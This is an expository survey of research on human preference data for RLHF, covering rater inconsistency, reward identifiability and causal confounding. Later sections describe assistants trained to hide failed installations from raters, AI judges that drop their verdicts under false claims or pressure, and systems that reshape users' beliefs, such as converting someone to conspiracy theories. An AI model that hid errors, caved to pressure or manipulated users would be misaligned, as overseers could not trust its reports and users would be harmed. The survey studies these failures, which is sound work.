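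A majority vote can work well for factual questions. If 25 raters are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But when the question is what a community thinks, the answer is the percentage of people who hold each view, and a majority vote discards those percentages. Keeping them in the dataset isn't enough, because a policy trained with a small β still gives nearly everyone the majority's choice.

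Authority is the most demanding role. Coyne argues that raters have it only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agree to be bound by their decisions. A vote for A could then be legitimate even though B has the higher average benefit, just as an election can be legitimate when the losing side cared more about the result. The data can't determine whether a minority deserves extra protection, because that is a moral question.

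Some of these roles are incompatible. Developers who remove raters for disagreeing with them can't then present the rest as the public's representatives. Coyne warns that doing so could make developers appear less responsible for a system's behaviour than they are. Vague instructions can also leave raters unsure whose standards to apply. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and could have applied company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree, though nobody has yet tested this by varying the instructions.

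Coyne recommends splitting the work by type of question. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, while knowledgeable raters check medication doses. A representative survey can show which words people find offensive, and a body with authority can decide whether the chatbot should take sides in political controversies. Someone must still decide how much each judgement counts when they conflict, and Coyne points out that this, too, could be done by designers, experts or representatives of the public.

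## Whether a rater's answer records a preference, 2022 to 2026

Every rule for combining raters' choices, from the Borda count to Nash learning, treats each choice as evidence of what somebody prefers. This requires that the rater has a preference between the two responses, that the task captures it, and that the rater would lean the same way if asked again. Developers can seldom check this, because the same rater rarely judges the same pair twice.

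Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for checking whether raters' answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine the answers. Raters may disagree because they want different things, but some answers may not reflect any preference at all.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Survey researchers met this problem decades earlier. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

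The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder case in 1995. People with a constructed preference have some basis for their answer, but they form their judgement when asked, from whatever comes to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

The harm done by answers that don't record a preference depends on whether they are random. Suppose raters with a real preference choose response A over response B 90% of the time, but 30% of all answers are coin flips. A then wins 78% of comparisons, and the gap between the fitted scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27, but the reward model still ranks A first. Raters without an opinion may not answer at random, however. If half of all answers came from raters who had no opinion and picked the longer response, and B was longer, A would win only 45% of comparisons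 and the ranking would reverse.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that variable answers can be informative. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference is reasonable. They object that the standard random utility model treats this rater the same as one who has no preference, or one whose answer depends on wording or the order of the responses.

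### Four kinds of answer

They sort raters' answers into four kinds, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses. Each example shows one rater's scores for the same response on different occasions.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
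| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread or misunderstood task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

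To check whether an answer records a genuine preference, developers can repeat the question later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or ask about several items that involve the same value. A genuine preference should stay consistent across all of these tests. However, none of them can show that two raters understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently while judging different qualities.

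Ghafouri and colleagues report that in 136 of 683 candidate pairs (20%), a PRISM rater had scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. An appendix gives a larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. The difference between the pools matters because a rater has good reason to score different responses to the same prompt differently. Even among the 136 cases, only 44 involved exactly the same prompt, response and model.

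The researchers classified 25 of these 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings and other generic messages were non-attitudes. This is partly a result of the classification rule, because the researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference that anyone might plausibly hold about it. They also examined only inconsistent answers, so the 57% figure can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

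Raters may also look less reliable when judged by their scores than by their choices. Someone who gives a greeting 10 one day and 100 another might still choose it over a rude reply every time. OpenAI abandoned ratings from 1 to 10 in 2019, partly because raters' standards shifted.

### The same request in different words

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts are, again on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that up to 100 raters had scored, and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

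In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse. Raters put the prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 8% of cases. For example, one rater gave 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

These results are better evidence of unstable judgement than the greetings are, but a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not everyone would agree with those decisions. One of the two requests about finding weaknesses in an app includes the words "without exploiting them", while the other is for detailed steps. A rater could reasonably find the second more harmful. On the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where neither prompt is harmful, 89% of raters were consistent.

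In a further survey of 15 people, two (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. This suggests that a safety dataset could depend heavily on which raters its developers keep.

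The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

To reach a verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The appendix doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. Splitting the raters at random would also change some verdicts, but the researchers don't report how many.

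The measure of inconsistency is also indirect. It isn't based on repeated questions. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random}}$$

A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in harm. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm looks very consistent. One who gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 90 to a request for methods looks inconsistent, despite judging more carefully. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter.

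Filtering can therefore show that a dataset's verdicts depend on which raters are kept, but not that the removed raters had no preferences or that the new verdicts are closer to what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by selecting raters by these traits. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

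Their most practical proposal is to repeat 5% to 8% of the items for each rater, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Such a test would directly measure how stable each rater's answers are on the choices that developers train on.

### Swapping a rater's choice

In the original choice-blindness experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, then the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the swap with chatbot responses from Anthropic's HH dataset.

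Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked why it was better. Participants couldn't see the two responses side by side on that page. They raised no objection to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which included the false claim that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

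Fifty people is a small sample, though the effect is so large that more participants would be unlikely to make it disappear. The larger difficulty is deciding what it means. Wu also had language models classify the explanations by which response they described, and then checked the results:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that the response is the wrong one | 9.0% |
| Describes the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
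| Describes the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In more than a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though they were looking at a different response. Their original choice evidently still influenced them. Only about a fifth clearly defended the response they had rejected.

Missing a swap is a failure of memory or attention, and it doesn't show that the rater had no preference when making the original choice. Some of the paired responses may also have been hard to tell apart, since the selection rule required only a modest difference in wording. A better test would be to show raters the same pairs again a week later, which Wu lists as future work.

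The experiment is stronger evidence about raters' explanations than about their recorded choices, because in ordinary data collection nobody swaps the responses and the recorded choice is the one the rater made. Developers who ask raters to justify their choices, either to learn what they value or to catch careless work, may get fluent reasons that had nothing to do with the choice.

### Telling AI judges what they chose

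AI judges used in place of people sometimes accept false claims about which response they preferred. Wu asked 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, to compare 200 pairs of responses and explain their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

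The models could detect the error by rereading their own explanations. When they had given only the letter of their choice, with no explanation, four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected the error almost every time.

A direct challenge changed models' choices far more often than a false memory did. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error affected the other two. Newer models may resist better, and an AI judge that labels a dataset usually gives one verdict, unchallenged. But the result is a reason not to show a judge which verdict the developers or the model under evaluation favor.

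### Wrong labels that accuracy doesn't reveal

To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu trained reward models on the HH dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved with 16% of labels wrong in a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% wrong in one with 2 billion. Yet the smaller model's accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong and 4.5 points with 30% wrong.

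The Bradley–Terry model predicts much of this. Suppose one response should beat another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If 24% of the labels are wrong at random, it wins 62% of the time and the gap falls to 0.49. It still ranks first, so accuracy, which depends only on the order, need not change. Halving every gap has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, and developers could undo it by halving β.

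Errors that fall on particular pairs can't be undone this way. With 30% of labels swapped at random, the smaller reward model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. When Wu instead swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the figure was 40%. Close pairs are also where raters are most likely to have no stable preference.

In a further test, corrupted reward models chose the best of up to 64 responses, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the winners. When half the labels were swapped, which leaves no information in them, choosing from more responses did not improve the winners' scores. The corrupted reward model's own scores still rose, as in over-optimisation.

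None of this establishes how many labels in a real dataset are wrong. The 91% is the share of swaps that people missed, so it can't be used as an error rate for their original choices.

### Confident answers that seem accurate

A stable preference can also mislead. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) finds that single overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but give too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency.

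The researchers generated responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgement when they were asked specifically to mark errors, so splitting "which is better?" into narrower questions doesn't necessarily remove the bias. The study also offers preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

A rater who trusts a confident tone would pass all of Ghafouri's consistency tests, because they would prefer the confident answer each time and in either order. This rater has a preference for answers that seem accurate, but the developers, and probably the rater too, want answers that are accurate. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests using trained raters with an incentive to be careful, or combining several raters' answers. Training seems the better remedy, since combining answers won't help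 if most raters share the bias.

### What a rater compares

Even a careful and consistent rater may be answering a different question from the one the reward model assumes. In the 2017 method, the model adds up the rewards within each clip and assumes that raters tend to prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

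$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where V* is the total reward that the best policy would earn from that point on.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. The first clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model puts the difference in regret into the logistic function and predicts that raters will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more realistic.

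The choice of model also affects identification, that is, whether unlimited comparisons would single out the right behaviour. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points half the time. On average, the risky action is better by half a point if the prize is 11 and worse by half a point if it is 9. With either prize, a rater who compares total rewards and never makes a mistake will always rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the comparisons can't reveal which action to take.

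A rater who judges regret evaluates the decision instead of its outcome. This rater prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the risky one wins. The comparisons therefore identify the better action, and Knox and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the dataset covers every possible pair.

Occasional mistakes by raters can make the usual model work in this example, because their frequency depends on the size of the prize. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would choose playing safe over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9. In practice, nobody could collect enough comparisons to tell these rates apart.

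Raters' mistakes don't help identify a constant added to the reward for every step, because the constant doesn't affect choices between equally long clips. It can still change the best policy. If every step earns 2 more points, a robot that lost 1 point per step until it reached its goal now gains 1, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

### Delivery vans and complete answers

To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to steer a delivery van around a grid. The workers earned money for reaching a destination and lost money for hitting a sheep. They then compared short clips of the van. After the team removed workers who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

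The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The two models gave people's actual choices probabilities of about 57% and 54%, so neither predicted individual choices well. Rewards learned with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, but both models did well with several hundred or more. The workers already knew what each event was worth, so the study tested how people compare clips when they know the goal, not how they decide what they want.

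The problem is smaller for chat assistants than for robots. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start in the same place, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, but not if it continues. For example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately, so a rater who prefers it must be thinking about what comes next.

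### What raters think the agent can do

Judging regret requires knowing what the best policy would do, and the trained agent may never be that good. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters judge a clip by what they believe the agent can do. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland, and an expert driver should take the cliff road. If a rater chooses the cliff road for that reason and the trained car steers badly, the car may go over the edge.

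In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) propose a model between total reward and regret. The rater adds the reward in the clip to a guess at how well the policy shown would do afterwards. The rater needs to know less than under the regret model, because they can extrapolate from the clip without working out the best possible play.

Suppose the clips end halfway along each road, the car currently steers badly, and the rater believes that training will help only a little. The four models then predict different choices:

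| Model of the rater | What counts besides the reward in the clip | Preferred road |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Nothing | Cliff |
| Regret | What a perfect driver would do next | Cliff |
| Belief-based | What the rater expects the trained car to do next | Inland |
| *SP3O* | What the car on display would do next | Inland |

A rater who expects training to fix the steering would choose the cliff road under the belief-based model but still choose the inland road under the *SP3O* model. The same choice can therefore mean "this is the better road" or "this is the better road for a car with this steering", and the dataset doesn't record which.

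Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect choices by showing people a video of a simulated car that drove either well or badly. Participants then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. After exclusions, 46 people remained in each of these two groups and in a control group that saw no video. People who saw bad driving favoured caution more than those who saw good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The video of bad driving, which showed a crash, may also have made people warier of danger in general, although their written comments suggested less confidence in this particular car.

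The researchers recommend showing raters typical examples of what the current policy does, and updating the examples as the policy improves. They warn that a developer could also select examples to steer raters towards the answers it wants. In their simulations, training usually worked best when the simulated rater had accurate beliefs about the agent's behaviour. However, when the agent made a random move 10% of the time, training worked better if the rater assumed that it made none.

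There is less evidence that the *SP3O* model describes how people choose. In the robot experiments of Assmus and colleagues, a program generated the preferences using the reward the policy went on to earn. The experiments therefore show that the training method works if raters choose this way.

### Clear differences in quality

Many comparisons don't raise these doubts. If one response answers the question and the other repeats it back, nearly any attentive rater will choose the first, whatever the day or the wording of the developers' instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such judgements probably reflect stable preferences. By their measure, most PluriHarms raters gave scores that varied less within a theme than within random sets of the same rater's scores.

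The success of the early assistants supports this reply. A second group of raters also preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, which would be very unlikely if the raters' answers had been mostly non-attitudes.

But clear differences become rarer as models improve, which may be why Anthropic found raters' choices harder to predict for replies from its later models. Developers also ask raters about political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice, where people are more likely to form a view only when asked.

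Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters a way to say that they have no preference, like the "can't tell" button of 2017, and counting how often they use it. Frequent use can reveal an unclear question or a pair about which people have no opinion.

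## What choices can reveal about what people want, 2000 to 2026

Even if every rater had stable preferences, paid attention and answered as many questions as developers liked, their choices might still fit more than one account of what they want. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it, and partially identified if several values would remain. More data of the same kind can't resolve that ambiguity. Some of it makes no difference to a trained model, but some could reverse the model's goal.

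### A term that depends on the prompt

Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. DPO relies on this ambiguity, which is the mildest kind. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an example in which the "prompt" is an engine's mileage and the two "answers" are to keep the engine or replace it.

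| Mileage | Action | True reward | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The difference in reward between keeping and replacing the engine is correct at both mileages (1.5 and 0.7), so the ambiguity doesn't affect which action is best. But the implicit reward for keeping the engine is slightly higher at high mileage than at low mileage, while the true rewards are 0.20 at high mileage and 1.00 at low. A developer who compared such scores across prompts, for instance to find the requests a model handles worst, could easily get the order wrong.

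### Reusing a reward in a new setting

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend this reasoning to other kinds of data. They work out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data the same, and which would leave the result of each use of the reward the same. Ambiguity in the data matters for a given use only if the rewards that fit the data would lead to different results.

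If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare complete runs of an agent, their choices can't determine two things about the reward function. One is any set of bonuses that cancel out over a run. For example, a robot might gain 5 extra points whenever it enters the kitchen and lose 5 whenever it leaves. A run that passes through the kitchen gains nothing overall from these bonuses, so raters' choices can't reveal them, but the bonuses also never change which policy is best, in the old setting or a new one.

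Comparisons also don't determine the reward for events that could not happen during training, and this can cause harm. If they cover only an assistant that writes text, they don't constrain the reward for sending an email or deleting a file. A reward model will still score such actions, but the score will depend on how the network happens to generalise.

Demonstrations in one setting can also leave unclear what a person would want in another. Suppose a shortcut ends on dry ground half the time, with a true reward of 2, and in a puddle half the time, with a true reward of 0. A person deciding whether to take it cares only about the average, 1. Rewards of 0 for dry ground and 2 for a puddle have the same average, so they explain the person's behaviour equally well. In a drier town, where the shortcut ends on dry ground 90% of the time, the true rewards average 1.8 but the reversed rewards average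 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new setting works differently from the old one.

Unlike demonstrations, noisy comparisons of whole runs avoid this problem, because raters can compare a run that ends on dry ground with one that ends in a puddle. The frozen reward models that failed to train new Atari agents in 2018 had a simpler problem. They had been trained on too few comparisons of the relevant situations.

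### Where strength of preference comes from

As in the earlier gamble example, raters who never make mistakes reveal only how they rank the options. If raters occasionally make mistakes, how often they do so can reveal the size of the reward gap between two options. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference depends heavily on exactly how people make mistakes.

The same choices can imply different strengths of preference, depending on how often raters are assumed to answer at random. If one response wins 73% of its comparisons and another, on a different prompt, wins 94%, the plain Bradley–Terry formula gives score gaps of 1.0 and 2.8, so the second preference is 2.8 times as strong. Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the gaps are 1.1 and 4.5, and the second preference is four times as strong.

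The same choices can also suggest different preferences, depending on how raters are assumed to choose. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that a rater has an ideal mix of responses. For example, a reference model might give short answers 80% of the time and long ones 20%, while a rater chooses each equally often. If the rater chooses responses in proportion to their share of the ideal mix, that mix is 50–50. If the rater instead judges each response relative to how often the reference model already gives it, the ideal mix is 80–20. Trained on these choices, DPO with β at 1 leaves the policy at 80–20, which matches the rater's ideal only under the second assumption.

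### Dropping the assumed curve

A link function converts the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that one is chosen over the other. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that a larger difference never makes the better response less likely to be chosen, and estimates the function's shape from the choices. Economists have long used such methods to study consumers' decisions.

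A chain of comparisons shows how this can work. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The two gaps are equal, whatever the curve, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. If A beats C 80% of the time, then any pair that splits 80–20 has twice the gap of a pair that splits 70–30. The logistic curve predicts 84% for A against C, so these choices would also rule it out.

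The overall scale of the reward and the term that depends on the prompt remain unknown. Kallus handles the unknown scale by setting a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, instead of fixing β. With that limit held constant, doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy.

One of his three methods alternates between fitting the curve and adjusting the policy. Another estimates the probability of each choice from comparisons with similar implicit reward gaps. The third, a variant of DPO, sums the gaps from two comparisons before applying the logistic loss, so it still relies partly on the logistic curve.

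Kallus tested these methods on simulated choices that departed from the logistic curve to varying degrees. At the largest departure, a gap of 1 gave the better response only a 56% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 2 gave it a 94% chance. DPO did well when the curve was logistic and got worse as the departure grew, while the method that used similar gaps did best throughout. In a small test with a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, DPO again got worse, and the DPO variant was the most stable of the three alternatives. A reward model generated the choices in the Qwen3 test, so that test doesn't show how far real raters depart from the logistic curve.

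The approach still assumes that one curve applies to every pair. People may well find two long technical answers harder to compare than two greetings, and equal gaps in reward would then produce different win rates. Kallus notes that if the noise can vary freely from pair to pair, and the better response is only guaranteed to win more than half the time, different reward functions fit the data equally well as long as they agree on which response in each pair is better. Strength of preference then generally can't be recovered from the data, except with very simple reward functions.

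### Who wrote the prompt

Raters' choices in the comparisons they saw don't necessarily show what they would choose in others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat predicting those other choices as a problem of cause and effect, like predicting how a patient would respond to a drug they never took. Medical trials assign drugs at random because doctors otherwise give different drugs to different kinds of patient. Chat services often have the person who wrote the prompt compare the answers, which is like letting patients choose their own drugs.

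In one example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and prefer the detailed ones. Other users ask simpler questions. A reward model trained on these choices may learn that detailed jargon is good for medical questions, although a worried patient who asked the same question might prefer a plain answer. The rater's expertise is a confounder because it affects both which texts the rater sees and which ones they prefer.

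Raters' choices can be used to predict preferences in other comparisons if two main conditions hold. No unrecorded factor can influence both the texts raters see and their preferences, and every kind of rater must have some chance of seeing every possible text. No dataset can include every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relax the second condition, requiring only that every kind of rater have some chance of seeing every combination of the features that affect people's choices, such as topic and length.

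They tested what happens when these conditions fail, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons with labels added so that each pair was judged on both standards. Their reward models took the rater's standard as an input. When raters who cared about helpfulness saw only prompts from the helpfulness data, and raters who cared about harmlessness saw only prompts from the harmlessness data, accuracy on the opposite combinations was just below 55%, not much better than guessing. All three designs failed this way. The models did better as the researchers mixed the prompts more evenly between the two standards.

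More data from the same arrangement would never have shown how a rater who cares about helpfulness judges a request for help with a crime. Developers can prevent this gap by assigning prompts to raters at random, as in a randomized trial, but not when the data are thumbs-up ratings from users who write their own prompts.

A milder version of the problem arises when two qualities usually occur together. In another test, the true reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. On test comparisons where the two qualities favored different responses, the reward model was right 64.5% of the time if they had been uncorrelated in training, and 59.7% if their correlation had been 0.6. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. Unlimited data would solve this version because some responses would still be truthful without following instructions, but a developer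 with a limited budget may see too few such responses.

### An error message the rater never sees

More varied comparisons don't help when raters can't see something that matters. If raters see everything and follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons of complete runs are enough to determine which policy is best. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when raters see only part of what an agent did and fill in the rest from their beliefs.

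In their main example, an assistant installs software by typing commands, and it can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A rater who sees an error message values the run at −5. If a rater sees no message and thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the computer alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, they value the run at −0.5. The rater will then choose a run with a hidden failure over one with a visible failure about 99% of the time, although the two are equally bad. Training the assistant with a reward model that perfectly predicts these choices therefore teaches it to hide its errors.

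Lang and colleagues prove that, when what the rater sees depends only on what happened, ordinary RLHF leads to the policy whose runs look best to the rater. If that policy isn't truly the best one, it must show what they call deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means making results look better than they are. Overjustification means doing worse at the task in order to make a good impression, as when an assistant fills the log with needless detail to reassure the user.

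Including the rater's beliefs in the model may not solve the problem, even if those beliefs are known exactly. In the example, comparisons show only that a run with no error message is worth −0.5 on average. Values of 0 for an untouched computer and −5 for a hidden failure fit this, but so do values of −1 and 4, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 is also −0.5. Under the second pair, hiding a failure would be the assistant's best option. Lang and colleagues find that this ambiguity disappears in some settings but is large enough in others to permit arbitrarily bad policies.

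The robot hand that seemed to hold a ball was an early case of this, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the rater's view. That fix is harder to apply to assistants that browse the web or run long programs, because showing raters everything would take too much of their time. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and co-authors, proposed that people should be able to ask a model what it knows about the things they can't see. Lang and colleagues wrote that doing this reliably was an unsolved problem.

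### Three explanations of the same behaviour

The most serious ambiguity is that many rewards fit the same behaviour, even if an observer sees everything a person does. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed this problem in 2000, when they published early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. They looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Their method assumes that the person is good at getting what they want.

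Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They divide behaviour into a reward R and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only the actions. Suppose someone orders tea instead of coffee every morning:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How the person decides |
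|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards |

All three explanations predict the same orders forever, but they call for different behaviour from a helpful assistant. It should bring tea in the first case and coffee in the second, and in the third the choice makes no difference. Watching the person in other cafés wouldn't help, because one can extend each explanation to cover whatever the person does there. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. So whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

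When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The anti-rational explanation differs from the rational one only by two minus signs, so it is about as short. The explanation with no goal is about as short as any explanation can be, because it consists of little more than the behaviour itself.

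They also argue that a sensible account of a real person is longer than these three, because it would have to separate what the person wants from each of the person's biases and measure those biases. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on it. The results on simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language.

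### The assumption inside the Bradley–Terry model

RLHF doesn't run into this problem in practice because the Bradley–Terry model has already settled it. The formula also has a mirror image:

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) = \sigma\big(-[(-r_A) - (-r_B)]\big)$$

The left side describes a rater who usually chooses the response with the higher reward. The right side describes a rater who wants the opposite and usually chooses the response with the lower reward. If A wins 73% of the time, both descriptions fit exactly, and collecting more comparisons can't show which is correct. Developers use the first because people generally choose what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but developers couldn't have learned it from the comparisons.

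A method that doesn't fix the curve linking rewards to choices in advance still assumes that people tend to choose the response with the higher reward. One of Kallus's methods can't distinguish a reward from its negative, so after training he checks whether responses with higher implicit rewards tend to win, and reverses the sign if they don't.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters' mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap in reward between two answers grows. When mistakes are systematic, the model treats them as preferences. If raters reliably choose confident answers because confidence makes false claims hard to spot, the fitted reward will favour confidence. The same choices would fit a reward for accuracy if the model included this weakness in the raters, and the choices can't show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this problem to David Hume's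 argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### When the system changes the person

The work described so far assumes that a person's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose preferences change, partly because of the AI system itself. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them at first, and values the first exposure at −100. But that exposure makes him a believer, and he values each later one at 100. Three exposures total 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will learn to convert him.

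Using only Bob's original preferences prevents this, but it can create the opposite problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that encourages a user's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them when it learned his preferences. The reward model in ordinary RLHF also reflects preferences from a single period. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training fixes the preferences when the data is collected and doesn't update them once people are using the model.

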